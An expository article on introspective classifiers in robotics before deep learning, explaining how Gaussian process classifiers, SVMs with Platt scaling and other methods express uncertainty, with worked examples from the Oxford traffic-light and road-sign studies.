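# Introspective classification in mobile robotics before deep learning

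## What did roboticists mean by an introspective classifier?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as image patches into "traffic light" and "background". Roboticists called a classifier introspective if it was confident when it was right and uncertain when it was wrong. Researchers developed the idea between about 2012 and 2016, mostly in the Mobile Robotics Group at the University of Oxford, shortly before deep neural networks became the usual tool of robot vision. The group compared several ready-made classifiers that roboticists used at the time, and argued that the more popular ones were too confident when they were wrong.

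In *Knowing When We Don't Know* (2013), Grimmett, Paul and colleagues ran five detectors on an image window that contained a traffic light, and all five labelled it as background. Two were Gaussian process classifiers, which average their predictions over many functions that fit the training data, and these were quite uncertain about the label. The other three, two support vector machines and LogitBoost, were highly confident. A support vector machine picks a single boundary between the classes, while LogitBoost adds up the outputs of many simple decision trees. If the detector is uncertain, the car can slow down, take another image or ask a human, but after a confident miss nothing prompts the car to do anything but drive on. This example is a single window, so it doesn't show how the five detectors behave in general.

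### What the standard scores leave out

Classifiers of this period usually worked on feature vectors rather than raw pixels. Engineers turned each image window into a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In the traffic-light work, the list had 200 entries, each recording how well a small template matched part of the window. The engineers then fitted the classifier's parameters to training data (feature vectors with correct labels) and measured its performance on test data, labelled examples not used in the fitting.

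Precision and recall are the usual scores for that last step. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 windows, of which 100 contain a traffic light. It reports 90 lights, and 81 of those reports are correct. Its precision is the share of its reports that are correct, 81/90 or 0.90. Its recall is the share of real lights that it found, 81/100 or 0.81. The F1 score combines the two as twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.85.

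Precision and recall do not depend on how confident the detector was in each decision. It missed 19 lights, and its scores would be the same whether it gave each one a 45% chance of being a light or a 0.1% chance. The five detectors in the 2013 paper had F1 scores between 0.940 and 0.956 on 2,000 test windows, so the standard scores gave a roboticist little reason to prefer one. Grimmett and colleagues called good precision and recall desirable but insufficient, because a robot can also act on its uncertainty, which these scores do not measure.

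Test scores also rest on an assumption common in machine learning theory, that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, so performance on the test set predicts performance in use. This assumption routinely fails for robots. The same parked car looks different in rain, in snow and at dusk, and a robot that runs for months will meet objects missing from its training data. Detection makes the problem worse because the "background" class has to represent everything that is not a traffic light, while its training examples are a few hundred random patches of street. More data would help, but the Oxford group expected that even the most thoroughly trained classifier would keep encountering unexpected inputs during long operation in the open world. They wanted a classifier that becomes less confident when this happens.

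### Putting a number on uncertainty

To compare classifiers the group needed a measure of uncertainty that meant the same thing for each of them. They chose normalised entropy. If a classifier gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … to c classes, the normalised entropy of its answer is

H = − (p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_c log p_c) / log c

The numerator is Shannon's entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Dividing by log c scales it to run from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1, when all classes are equally likely. With two classes and base-2 logarithms, the denominator is 1, so a classifier that gives 0.9 to one class and 0.1 to the other has a normalised entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47.

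| Probability of the favoured class | Normalised entropy | Best-versus-second-best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The last column gives an alternative measure from the literature on active learning, in which a program chooses the examples for a human to label. It equals 1 minus the gap between the two highest class probabilities. With two classes, both measures put answers in the same order, but with three the order can differ. Probabilities of one half, one half and zero score 1 on the alternative measure, and so do three equal thirds, although the classifier has ruled out a class only in the first case. Their normalised entropies are 0.63 and 1.

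The entropy measure depends only on the classifier's own probabilities, so a low value shows that the classifier is confident but not whether that confidence is justified. It also barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. Probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a million both give an entropy close to zero, but the difference matters greatly for a robot that must weigh the chance of hitting somebody.

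### Three properties under one name

The 2013 paper defined introspective capacity as the ability to temper overconfident classifications by assessing "how qualified the system is to make a judgement" on the input at hand. Three years later, in a longer journal version titled *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues called it the ability to associate "an appropriate assessment of confidence with any test case". They meant that the classifier should be confident when it is correct and make mistakes only when its uncertainty is high. They admitted that a formal account of a perfectly introspective classifier was hard to give. Their discussion also doesn't distinguish between three properties that are better treated separately.

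A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a calibrated detector gives windows a 0.9 chance of containing a light, about nine in ten of them do. The journal paper proposes something like this as its more rigid standard, but says that classifications with an *uncertainty* of 0.9 should be wrong one time in ten. "Uncertainty" looks like a slip for "confidence", because a calibrated two-class classifier whose normalised entropy is 0.9 gives its favoured class a probability of about 0.68, and so is wrong nearly one time in three.

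Another property is ranking, which means a classifier assigns more uncertainty to its errors than to its correct answers. The journal paper describes this as a strong correlation between confidence and correctness. Ranking depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so the probabilities themselves can be very inaccurate.

Grimmett and colleagues proposed that a key part of introspection is a classifier's potential to become less certain the further an input lies from its training data. They reasoned that an input within a dense cluster of examples from one class probably belongs to that class, while an input far from every example could be anything.

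A classifier can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose detectors A, B and C judge the same 100 windows and all get the same 80 right, so their precision, recall and F1 are identical.

Detector A attaches a probability of 0.8 to every answer, and 80 of its 100 answers are right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the 20 errors. Detector B attaches 0.60 to each correct answer and 0.55 to each error. Its ranking is perfect, so a threshold between the two values would catch every error. But it is badly calibrated, because its answers at 0.60 are always right and those at 0.55 are always wrong. Detector C attaches 0.95 to 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 0.575 to the other 40, of which 23 are right. It is calibrated and ranks its errors fairly well. But it may also attach 0.95 to its answer for a kind of object that appeared in neither the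 training nor the test data, and its results on the 100 windows don't rule this out.

A detector can also fail in the opposite way, by being uncertain about unfamiliar inputs but overconfident about familiar ones that are hard to classify. It might give 0.5 to everything far from its training data and 0.95 to everything near it, including the windows where red lights and red tail lamps look much alike.

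Which property a robot needs depends on how it uses the classifier's output. If it passes its most doubtful cases to a human operator, ranking its predictions by confidence is enough. If it weighs the harm of a collision against the delay of a needless stop, it needs accurate probabilities, because it multiplies each by its probability. A robot that leaves the conditions of its training also needs some uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs, since its calibration and ranking on the old data may no longer hold.

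The Oxford group's own ideal classifier leans towards ranking rather than calibration. In a corrigendum that mainly revised the journal paper's results on decision making, the group simulated two classifiers. Each gives a score between 0 and 1, with scores above 0.5 counting as "object present", and each is wrong 25% of the time. The "uniform" classifier is equally likely to be wrong at every score, so its confidence carries no information about its correctness. The "optimal" classifier makes mistakes only at scores around 0.5. The corrigendum describes it as always correct below a given level of uncertainty. On that description it is not calibrated, because answers that are never wrong should have a probability of 1, and it is underconfident about many of them.

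Real classifiers raised the same difficulty. The journal paper also tested a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, which was often accurate but rarely gave probabilities far from 0.5. Grimmett and colleagues said it was perhaps introspective, but less useful than a classifier that can also be confident when correct. They considered it more important to avoid confident errors than to give confident correct answers. They also noted that an evaluator cannot judge how introspective a classifier is if it makes no errors, unless the evaluator tests it on inputs that belong to none of its classes.

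The group expected introspection to be a property of a classification framework, such as support vector machines in general, more than of any one trained classifier, because each framework behaved in much the same way from task to task in their experiments. But they noted that changing the kernel, the function that determines which inputs count as similar, could alter a classifier's behaviour a great deal. This qualification seems important, since it means that a comparison between two frameworks is always partly a comparison of the settings chosen for them.

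Other engineers adopted a simpler version. Slides by the University Defence Research Collaboration (UDRC, 2014) cite the traffic-light work and distinguish a detector's accuracy (the percentage of samples it gets right) from its reliability (which concerns variation in its confidence). The UDRC was working on military sensing and was interested in the effect on an operator's trust.

### Where the idea came from

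Pattern recognition had allowed machines to decline to answer since the 1950s. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) dealt with machines that read printed characters, which worn type and electrical noise often spoil. Chow used statistical decision theory to find the system with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. This system rejects a character when the probability of the likeliest reading falls below a threshold, which depends on the losses assigned to errors and rejections. If a wrong reading has a loss of 1 and a rejection, which sends the character to a clerk, has a loss of 0.1, the machine should reject whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 0.1. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave a general relation between the error and rejection rates and showed that the error rate can be calculated from the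 rejection behaviour alone.

This reject option already does much of what the roboticists wanted, but it is optimal only if the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The Oxford group instead kept the decision rule and asked which classifiers produce probabilities good enough to use in it.

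Work on safety-critical systems had come closer still. In *Representing classifier confidence in the safety critical domain*, Bailey, Everson and colleagues (2004) studied classifiers that predict whether trauma patients will die. They averaged predictions over thousands of models, sampled in proportion to how plausible the data made each one. If the share of models whose predictions differed from the overall prediction exceeded a preset threshold, the system marked the case "unsure". With 5,000 models and a threshold of 1 in 100, for example, it would do so if more than 50 models differed.

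The method can distinguish cases that normalised entropy cannot. Suppose two patients each have an average predicted survival probability of 0.7. Every model gives 0.7 for the first patient, while for the second, 70% of the models give 1 and the rest give 0. The normalised entropy of the average is 0.88 in both cases, but all the models favour survival for the first patient and 30% predict death for the second. Bailey and colleagues also wanted a safety-critical classifier to be equivocal about inputs "far away" from its training data, and chose a distance weighting that made it so. One medical paper therefore combined model averaging, abstention and uncertainty about distant inputs nine years before the traffic-light example. Neither of the two Oxford papers cites it or Chow. They claim only to be the first in robotics to characterise commonly used classifiers in this way, which the older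 work does not contradict.

They did cite a strand of learning theory. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined a learner that must either answer to within a small error ε or say "I don't know". After abstaining, it learns the true answer. It may be inaccurate only with some small probability δ, and it may abstain only a limited number of times. The paper's simplest general method keeps a list of every hypothesis that agrees with the data so far. The learner answers when all of these hypotheses give the same answer. Otherwise it abstains, then removes the hypotheses that turn out wrong. In one example, one patron of a bar starts fights and another prevents them. With 10 patrons there are 90 possible pairs, so the learner needs at most 89 abstentions to predict whether any given crowd will fight. A learner that only memorised crowds might need 1,024.

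The framework closely resembles introspection, since doubt again comes from disagreement among models that the data have not ruled out. It also does not assume that test inputs resemble training inputs, because an adversary may choose the inputs. However, its guarantee of accuracy requires the true function to be among the candidates, which a robot's designer can rarely promise.

Grimmett and colleagues raised a different objection, that the guarantee is the same for false alarms and misses, whereas for an autonomous vehicle one is usually much more serious than the other. This is only partly fair, because a learner of this kind can output a probability, and a designer can then weight the two errors unequally. But estimating a probability precisely takes many observations. Li and colleagues' bound for estimating the bias of a single coin to within 0.01, with 95% assurance, is about 18,400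 observations. If a missed pedestrian is a thousand times as bad as a needless stop, the car has to distinguish probabilities of around 0.001 from zero, and for an error of 0.001 the bound is 1.8 million.

The word "introspection" reached robotics by another route. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) credit its introduction to a doctoral thesis from their own university, Carnegie Mellon. That thesis, Morris's *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments* (2007), covers robots that explore mines, tunnels and caves, where people can't easily reach a machine in trouble. Unexpected disturbances, failing hardware and software with invalid assumptions can all make it hard for such a robot to determine its own condition. Morris's framework monitored the robot's operating state and used that information in planning. Morris made a narrower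 claim than Daftry and colleagues did, to be the first to develop robotic introspection for autonomy on a field robot, which leaves room for earlier uses in the laboratory.

Morris's thesis was about the state of a whole machine and had little to do with the probabilities of a classifier. The Oxford papers do not cite it; Daftry and colleagues connected the two later. They also changed the meaning of "introspective" again. Their system learns to predict from the camera image alone whether a vision algorithm is likely to fail, without using that algorithm's own confidence. According to *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021), a perception algorithm was called introspective in early work if it could predict errors in its output, and in later work it also had to estimate the probability of an error, given the region of raw sensor data on which the output depends.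 In the 2021 system, a neural network makes this prediction for a separate program that estimates depth from stereo images. The Oxford group instead wanted the uncertainty to come from the same calculation as the answer, and they thought the Gaussian process classifier was built to provide it.

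## How does a Gaussian process classifier become less sure far from its training data?

Most classifiers learn a single function in training and use it for every later prediction. Grimmett and colleagues illustrated the alternative, averaging over many functions, with a drawing of two clusters of points, one for each class, and a new point some way off. Many straight lines separate the clusters. A classifier that uses only one of these lines places the new point on one side of it, often with high confidence. A classifier can instead average the predictions of every plausible line, giving more weight to lines that fit the training data better. The lines give different predictions for the new point, so the average probability is closer to one half. Near the clusters, almost all the lines give the same prediction, so the average stays confident.

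This is model averaging. Write m for a model and D for the training data. A single-boundary classifier picks one m and predicts with p(y | m, x), the probability of label y for input x under that model. Averaging uses all of them, each weighted by its probability given the data:

p(y | D, x) = ∫ p(y | m, x) p(m | D) dm

A Gaussian process classifier (GPC) can compute this average over curved functions as well as straight ones. The Oxford group used an existing method. Williams and Barber (1998) had developed a version of it fifteen years earlier in *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*, and Rasmussen and Williams (2006) covered it in a chapter of their textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*.

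### A prior over functions

The classifier uses a latent function f, which is not observed directly, to assign a real number to every input. In a traffic-light detector, a large positive value means the image window probably contains a light, a large negative value means it is probably background, and zero favours neither. A link function turns this value into a probability. The usual choice is Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, an S-shaped curve with Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(2) = 0.977.

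Before training, the classifier's prior distribution over f is a Gaussian process, which means that the values of f at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The prior mean is normally zero everywhere, so every input starts with a probability of 0.5. The kernel, a function k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the values of f at x and x′, and so determines how much knowing one value reduces uncertainty about the other.

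The Oxford group used two kernels. The squared exponential kernel is

k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−d² / 2l²)

where d is the distance between the two feature vectors, l is the length scale and σ_f² is the signal variance, the prior variance of f at any single input. The correlation between two values of f is 0.61 when the inputs are one length scale apart, 0.14 at two length scales and 0.01 at three. A training example therefore has almost no influence beyond about three length scales. The linear kernel is the scalar product of the two feature vectors plus a constant. It restricts f to flat functions, which are straight lines if there is only one feature, and a training example then influences f at any distance.

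Training sets the length scale and the other kernel parameters to the values that maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels after averaging over f. The Oxford classifiers therefore averaged over functions but used a single setting of the kernel parameters, whereas Williams and Barber had averaged over those parameters too. The length scale determines what counts as far from the training data, so a GPC with one fixed length scale does not account for uncertainty in that distance.

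### Why the classifier needs an approximation

Each training label changes the distribution over f. If the example at x has the label "light", the classifier multiplies the prior by Φ(f(x)), which is close to 1 where f(x) is large and positive, and close to 0 where it is large and negative. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, describe this as softly cutting off the half of the prior that is incompatible with the label. The result is lopsided and no longer Gaussian. With several hundred examples, the classifier would have to integrate over several hundred latent values, and that integral has no exact formula.

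Grimmett and colleagues used an approximation called expectation propagation. It replaces the effect of each label with a Gaussian-shaped factor, so that the whole product becomes Gaussian, and then improves the factors in turn:

1. Remove the factor for one training example from the current approximation.
2. Put the exact term Φ back in its place.
3. Calculate the total mass, mean and variance of the result for that example's latent value. With the cumulative Gaussian link, all three have exact formulas.
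4. Choose a new Gaussian factor that reproduces these three numbers.
5. Move on to the next example, and repeat the whole cycle until the factors stop changing.

Kuss and Rasmussen could not prove that this procedure always converges for the classifier, but they never saw it fail to converge.

The choice of approximation affects how confident the classifier is. Williams and Barber had used Laplace's method, which centres a Gaussian on the peak of the lopsided distribution and sets its width from the curvature there. The peak can be far from most of the probability. If the prior has a standard deviation of 5, as in an illustration by Kuss and Rasmussen, and there is a single example, labelled "light", the distribution of f at that example peaks at about 1.9 but has a mean of 3.9. The exact probability that a second, identical window also contains a light is 0.91. Expectation propagation gives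 0.88, and Laplace's method only 0.77.

The gap can be much wider on real data. Kuss and Rasmussen trained classifiers to distinguish handwritten threes from fives, and compared both approximations with a slow sampling method that becomes exact if run for long enough. For one digit, shown as a typical example of where the methods differ, expectation propagation gave one of the classes a probability below 0.1%, in close agreement with the sampling, while Laplace's method gave it about 18%. Such differences barely show up in accuracy. When the task was to predict the sex of crabs in a data set of 200, both approximations had an error rate of 2.0%, but the predictions carried 0.91 bits of information about the true label with expectation propagation and 0.68 bits with Laplace's method.

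A poor approximation can therefore make a GPC uncertain, and an experimenter looking only at normalised entropy might mistake this uncertainty for introspection. The Oxford group's full GPCs use expectation propagation, which makes this less of a concern.

### Averaging over the latent value

After training, the classifier has an approximate mean vector m and covariance matrix A for the latent values at its training points. Let K be the matrix of prior covariances between the training points, and k\* the list of prior covariances between a new input x\* and each of them. The latent value at x\* then has

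mean μ = k\*ᵀ K⁻¹ m

variance σ² = k(x\*, x\*) − k\*ᵀ (K⁻¹ − K⁻¹ A K⁻¹) k\*

The mean is a weighted sum of the new input's covariances with the training points. The variance is its prior value, k(x\*, x\*), minus a second term, which is how much the training data reduce the uncertainty about f at x\*.

The last step averages Φ(f) over this distribution. There is a shortcut, which follows from a remark in Rasmussen and Williams's textbook that Bortolussi (2015), in *Gaussian Processes*, reproduces in a set of lecture slides. Using Φ as the link is equivalent to adding standard Gaussian noise to f and checking whether the sum is positive. Since f has mean μ and variance σ², the sum has mean μ and variance 1 + σ². The probability that it is positive is

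p = Φ( μ / √(1 + σ²) )

Suppose the latent mean is 2. If the variance is 0.1, the classifier divides 2 by √1.1 and gets Φ(1.91), or about 0.97. If the variance is 8, it divides by √9 = 3 and gets Φ(0.67), or about 0.75. The normalised entropies of these two predictions are about 0.19 and 0.82. If the classifier used only the mean, it would give Φ(2), or about 0.977, in both cases.

With two classes, this average changes the confidence but not the label. Dividing μ by a positive number can't change its sign, and p is above 0.5 exactly when μ is positive. That is why Kuss and Rasmussen found similar error rates for two approximations whose probabilities were so different. (With three or more classes the label can change, because a class with a slightly lower mean but a much larger variance may have the highest latent value most often.)

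The robot's action can still change. Suppose missing a light is nine times as bad as stopping for nothing. A car should then stop whenever the probability of a light exceeds 0.1. At a latent mean of −2, the detector's label is "background" whatever the variance. But if the variance is 0.1, the probability of a light is 0.03 and the car should drive on, while if the variance is 8, the probability is 0.25 and the car should stop.

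The average hides a difference between inputs, as it did with Bailey and colleagues' two trauma patients. A latent mean of 0.7 with a variance of 0.1 gives a probability of about 0.75, the same as a mean of 2 with a variance of 8. One would expect the smaller mean and variance where the training data are plentiful but the two classes overlap. The larger mean and variance suggest an input that the training data hardly cover. More training examples would help much more with the unfamiliar input than with the ambiguous one. To tell them apart, a robot would have to use σ² itself, which the GPC already calculates.

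### Far from the data

With the squared exponential kernel, every entry of k\* shrinks towards zero as the new input moves away from all the training points. The mean is a weighted sum of those entries, so it also approaches zero. The term subtracted from the variance shrinks towards zero too, so the variance rises towards σ_f². The probability therefore approaches Φ(0), which is 0.5.

The example with a single labelled light and a prior standard deviation of 5 shows how this happens.

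| Distance from the example, in length scales | Latent mean | Latent variance | Φ(mean), without averaging | Probability with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.91 | 9.7 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 2.37 | 19.4 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 24.7 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 25.0 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

At a distance of three length scales, the last two columns almost agree. A GPC with this kernel is uncertain at great distances because its prior has zero mean and the kernel fades with distance. Averaging is not the cause, since a classifier that used only the mean would also end up at 0.5. Averaging matters at intermediate distances. At one length scale, the mean alone gives a probability of 0.99 based on a single example, and averaging lowers it to 0.70. In both of their main papers, Grimmett and colleagues explain why GPCs are introspective mostly by averaging, but for this kernel that seems to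 be only half of the explanation.

The strength of the effect also depends on the signal variance, σ_f², because the latent variance can never exceed it. The kernel formula printed in both papers omits σ_f², which amounts to setting it to 1. If it were 1, averaging could divide the mean by at most √2, and a latent mean of 2 would still give a probability of at least 0.92. *Driven Learning for Driving* (Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues, 2013) uses the same kernel to detect traffic lights and includes σ_f², so the other two papers probably just left it out of the notation. Values far above 1 are plausible, since Kuss and Rasmussen set σ_f² to about 800 in their close study of the handwritten digits.

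The final value of 0.5 is an assumption built into the prior. If a detector examines ten background windows for every traffic light, a window unlike the training data is perhaps more likely to be background, and a calibrated classifier would then give it a probability below 0.5 of being a light. The GPC instead outputs 0.5, the probability with the highest entropy. This is cautious and suits a robot that can stop or ask for help, but it isn't evidence that half of all such windows contain lights.

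With a linear kernel, the classifier can instead become more confident as it moves away from its training data. Here f is a linear function with an uncertain slope. Along any straight path away from the data, the mean and standard deviation of f both grow in proportion to the distance, so their ratio approaches a constant, and so does the probability. Suppose that in some direction the slope has a mean of 1 per unit of distance and a standard deviation of 0.5, and ignore the uncertainty about the intercept. The probability is then Φ(1/√1.25) = 0.81 at one unit, 0.975 at ten units, and never more than Φ(2) = 0.977. Averaging over the possible slopes creates this limit, since a single line with slope 1 would give a probability that approaches 1. But the limit can still be very high. If the slope's standard deviation were 0.2, it would be Φ(5), which leaves a chance of error of about 3 in 10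 million.

The linear GPC stays uncertain far from its training data only in directions where the plausible slopes include both positive and negative values. The Oxford group's drawing of straight lines shows such a case, with a new point placed where different lines would assign it to different classes. If the point were further out behind one of the clusters, nearly every line would assign it to the same class.

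Their experiments fit this account only loosely. In the 2013 paper, Grimmett and colleagues trained GPCs on two types of road sign and tested them on five others. The squared exponential kernel gave a higher mean entropy than the linear kernel on four of the five, in one case 0.50 against 0.25. When they repeated the experiment for the journal paper, with forty runs per sign, the kernels' mean entropies differed by less than 0.03 on every sign. If the new signs had been many length scales from the training data, the squared exponential GPC should have had an entropy close to 1 on all of them. Its means in the two studies ranged from 0.26 to 0.93, which suggests that many of the new signs were close enough to the training data for it to affect the predictions. If so, the experiments hardly tested how the kernels differ at extreme distances. That difference may matter more in detection, where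 the background can contain anything. In the corrigendum to the journal paper, after additional runs, Grimmett and colleagues reported that the linear GPC had made some catastrophic decisions on images of cars.

### The unfamiliar may not be far away

All of this concerns inputs far from the training data, but Grimmett and colleagues acknowledged in the journal paper that nobody can guarantee a new class of object will be far away. A kernel compares inputs as though it had first mapped them into another space, and the group could only hope that this mapping would keep new classes apart from old ones. They thought this cast doubt on "the sanity of using distance in kernel space as a metric for uncertainty", even though they had proposed in the same paper that uncertainty which grows with distance is a key ingredient of introspection.

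The kernel's opacity isn't the real difficulty with the kernels they used, although they blamed it and warned that two points close together in feature space might not be close in kernel space. With the linear kernel, the distances in the two spaces are the same. With the squared exponential kernel, the squared distance in kernel space is 2σ_f²(1 − exp(−d²/2l²)), which rises steadily with d, the distance in feature space. Points that are close in one space are therefore close in the other, relative to the length scale.

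The worry is stronger for kernels with a separate length scale for each feature. In an earlier Oxford project, Paul, Triebel and colleagues used such a kernel to label laser scans of buildings, trees, hedges and cars (*Semantic Categorization of Outdoor Scenes with Uncertainty Estimates*). If a feature does not help to separate the known classes, training can stretch its length scale until the feature has almost no effect on the classifier. The classifier would then treat a new kind of object as familiar if it differed from the old ones only in that feature.

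Converting the image into a feature vector, which happens before the kernel is applied, is even less reliable. Paul and colleagues described each segment of a scan with 113 numbers and then reduced these to 10, keeping the directions in which their data varied most. An object that was unusual only in the discarded directions would have features like those of typical training examples, and no choice of kernel could separate it from them. The template features in the traffic-light work carry a similar risk. An object unlike anything in training might match all the templates poorly, but so might an ordinary stretch of wall, so the detector could confidently label the object as background.

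Resemblance to the training data can have the same effect even when the features work well. Of the unseen road signs, the journal paper's classifiers were most confident about the 70 km/h speed limit. Grimmett and colleagues suggested that this was because it resembles the "lorries prohibited" sign from training. Both signs are round with a red border. By the GPC's measure of distance, the speed limit sign is fairly close to the training data, although it belongs to neither of the classes the classifier was trained on.

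If a new object's feature vector is several length scales from every training example, a GPC with a squared exponential kernel will be uncertain about it. Whether new objects lie that far away depends on the features and on the length scale, which is fitted to the known classes. Neither the prior nor the averaging can ensure it. Experiments with unseen classes therefore test the features and the classifier together. They can still show which of several classifiers works better with the same features, but high uncertainty about one unseen class is weak evidence that the classifier will be uncertain about another. Distance-aware neural networks were later designed to learn features that guarantee this separation between new objects and the training examples.

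### The price of averaging, and a cheaper version

A GPC needs more memory and computing time than any of the other classifiers the Oxford group compared. It stores a covariance for every pair of training points and inverts the resulting matrix, so with n points the memory grows as n² and the time as n³. The traffic-light detector in the journal paper had 750 training windows, so its matrix had about 560,000 entries. A set of 75,000 windows, a hundred times as large, would need about 10,000 times the memory and a million times the computation.

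The group's remedy was the informative vector machine (IVM), a sparse GPC that bases its approximation on a subset of the training points called the active set. It builds this set one point at a time. At each step it considers how much every remaining point would reduce the entropy of the current Gaussian approximation, and adds the point with the largest reduction. For a Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, the reduction is

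ΔH = ½ log |Σ before| − ½ log |Σ after|

where |Σ| is the determinant, a measure of the volume over which the distribution spreads. With base-2 logarithms, a point that cuts the determinant to a quarter is worth one bit. A window almost identical to one already in the active set is worth very little, because the classifier already knows roughly what f must be there. This suits video from a moving car. The Paris traffic-light images came from a camera that took 25 frames a second, so most of them closely resemble their neighbours.

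The choice of active set and the best kernel parameters depend on each other, so the IVM alternates between choosing the active set with the parameters fixed and fitting the parameters with the active set fixed. This process isn't guaranteed to converge, but Grimmett and colleagues found that a few rounds were enough in practice. The trained IVM predicts in the same way as a full GPC, including the averaging step.

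The time saved depends on how the active set grows. With n training points and s active points, the time for a sparse method of this kind grows as n × s² instead of n³, as Paul and colleagues noted of the one they used. If s has a fixed limit, the time grows only in proportion to n. But the Oxford group set s to a fixed fraction of n, 0.4 in the journal paper and 0.2 in most of the experiments by Triebel and colleagues, so the time is still cubic in n, though multiplied by 0.16 or 0.04. This was enough for their small training sets. Triebel and colleagues trained an IVM in about 1.5 seconds on a single processor core, against about ten minutes for a support vector machine. Most of the ten minutes presumably went on searching for good settings, since they tried 144 combinations with ten-fold cross-validation, while the IVM fits its kernel parameters directly.

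Leaving out training points should also affect confidence. With the kernel parameters held fixed, every observation reduces the latent variance, so a classifier that uses only some of its data will have higher variance in parts of the feature space than one that uses all of it. Triebel and colleagues tested this with 550 training windows and 11,000 test windows, each set containing ten background windows for each traffic light. They trained IVMs with active fractions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 (110 to 550 points) and compared them with a full GPC.

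Larger active sets gave more confident classifiers, but the gain was very small above a fraction of 0.6. The IVMs at 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 all behaved much like the full GPC. The sparsest IVM, with a fraction of 0.2, was the most cautious but still useful. If a robot had accepted only its answers with a normalised entropy below 0.5, it would have received about 6,000 correct classifications and fewer than 10 wrong ones, leaving roughly 5,000 windows to re-examine or pass to a human. These figures come from a single round of training and testing, so small differences between the curves may not mean much.

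Triebel and colleagues saw the rise in confidence as a good sign because they thought a truly introspective classifier should become more confident with more data. According to the journal paper, confidence rose for both correct and wrong classifications. A larger active set thus seems to raise the classifier's confidence in general, without necessarily making it better at separating its errors from its correct answers. Some of the uncertainty of the IVMs in the Oxford experiments, which had fractions of 0.2 and 0.4, therefore came from discarding data that a full GPC would have used.

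In the journal paper, the IVM often seemed more introspective than the full GPC with the same type of kernel, although it used only 40% of the training points. Grimmett and colleagues suspected that the software was the reason. Besides differing in sparsity, the two implementations came from different libraries, and the IVM's was probably better at finding good kernel parameters, which control how quickly confidence falls with distance from the training data.

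## How do support vector machines, boosting and random forests arrive at their confidence?

A GPC calculates a latent mean and a latent variance for each input, and both affect the probability it outputs. The other classifiers in the Oxford comparison each calculate only one number. A support vector machine (SVM) calculates a score that grows with the input's distance from a boundary, LogitBoost sums the outputs of small decision trees, and a random forest counts its trees' votes. None of these numbers measures how far an input is from the training data.

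### The margin and Platt scaling

An SVM gives an input x the score

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b

where the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ, yᵢ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, k is the kernel, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the bias b. The sign of the score gives the label. With a linear kernel the formula reduces to f(x) = w·x + b, so the boundary, where f = 0, is a flat plane. The parallel planes where f = +1 and f = −1 are the edges of the margin, which is 2/‖w‖ wide. Training minimises

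½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

where ξᵢ is the amount by which example i falls short of its own edge, and C determines how heavily a shortfall counts against a wide margin.

Training gives a weight of zero to examples well beyond the margin, and the classifier can discard them. The remaining examples are the support vectors. A trained SVM therefore retains little information about where most of its training data were, and a linear SVM needs only the weight vector w and the bias b.

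The score can be any real number. To turn it into a probability, the Oxford group used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(A f + B))

A is normally negative, and its size determines how steep the curve is. B moves the curve sideways, so that p is 0.5 at a score of −B/A instead of at zero. The fit maximises the likelihood of the labels in a calibration set of examples not used to train the SVM. If it used the training examples, which an SVM may separate perfectly, the curve could become a step from 0 to 1.

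Platt also replaced the curve's target values of 1 and 0 with (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for positive examples and 1/(N₋ + 2) for negative ones, where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of each. With 200 of each, the targets are 0.995 and 0.005. These targets keep the curve from becoming infinitely steep when the calibration examples also separate perfectly, as the Oxford group's two training signs very nearly did. The group's software used a more reliable fitting procedure from *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* (Lin et al., 2007).

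### Why distance from the boundary is a poor guide to familiarity

With a linear kernel, the score grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary. If A is −2 and B is 0, the probability is 0.88 at the edge of the margin, 0.998 at a score of 3, and about two billionths below 1 at a score of 10. Each extra unit of score multiplies the odds by 7.4, even if no training example scored above 3. A linear GPC can also become very confident far from its data, but its uncertainty about the slope limits that confidence.

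The score also doesn't change with movement parallel to the boundary. A traffic-light window has 200 features, so the boundary has 199 dimensions, and a window can differ from all the training windows along any of them and still get the same score. The SVM will be uncertain about such a window only if it happens to lie near the boundary.

The squared exponential kernel, which SVM users call the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, instead shrinks towards zero with distance, so the sum approaches zero and the score approaches b far from all the support vectors. *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition* (Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues, 2016) uses this to prove that the region an RBF SVM labels positive is bounded if and only if b is negative. If b is positive, the SVM assigns every point far enough from the support vectors to the positive class.

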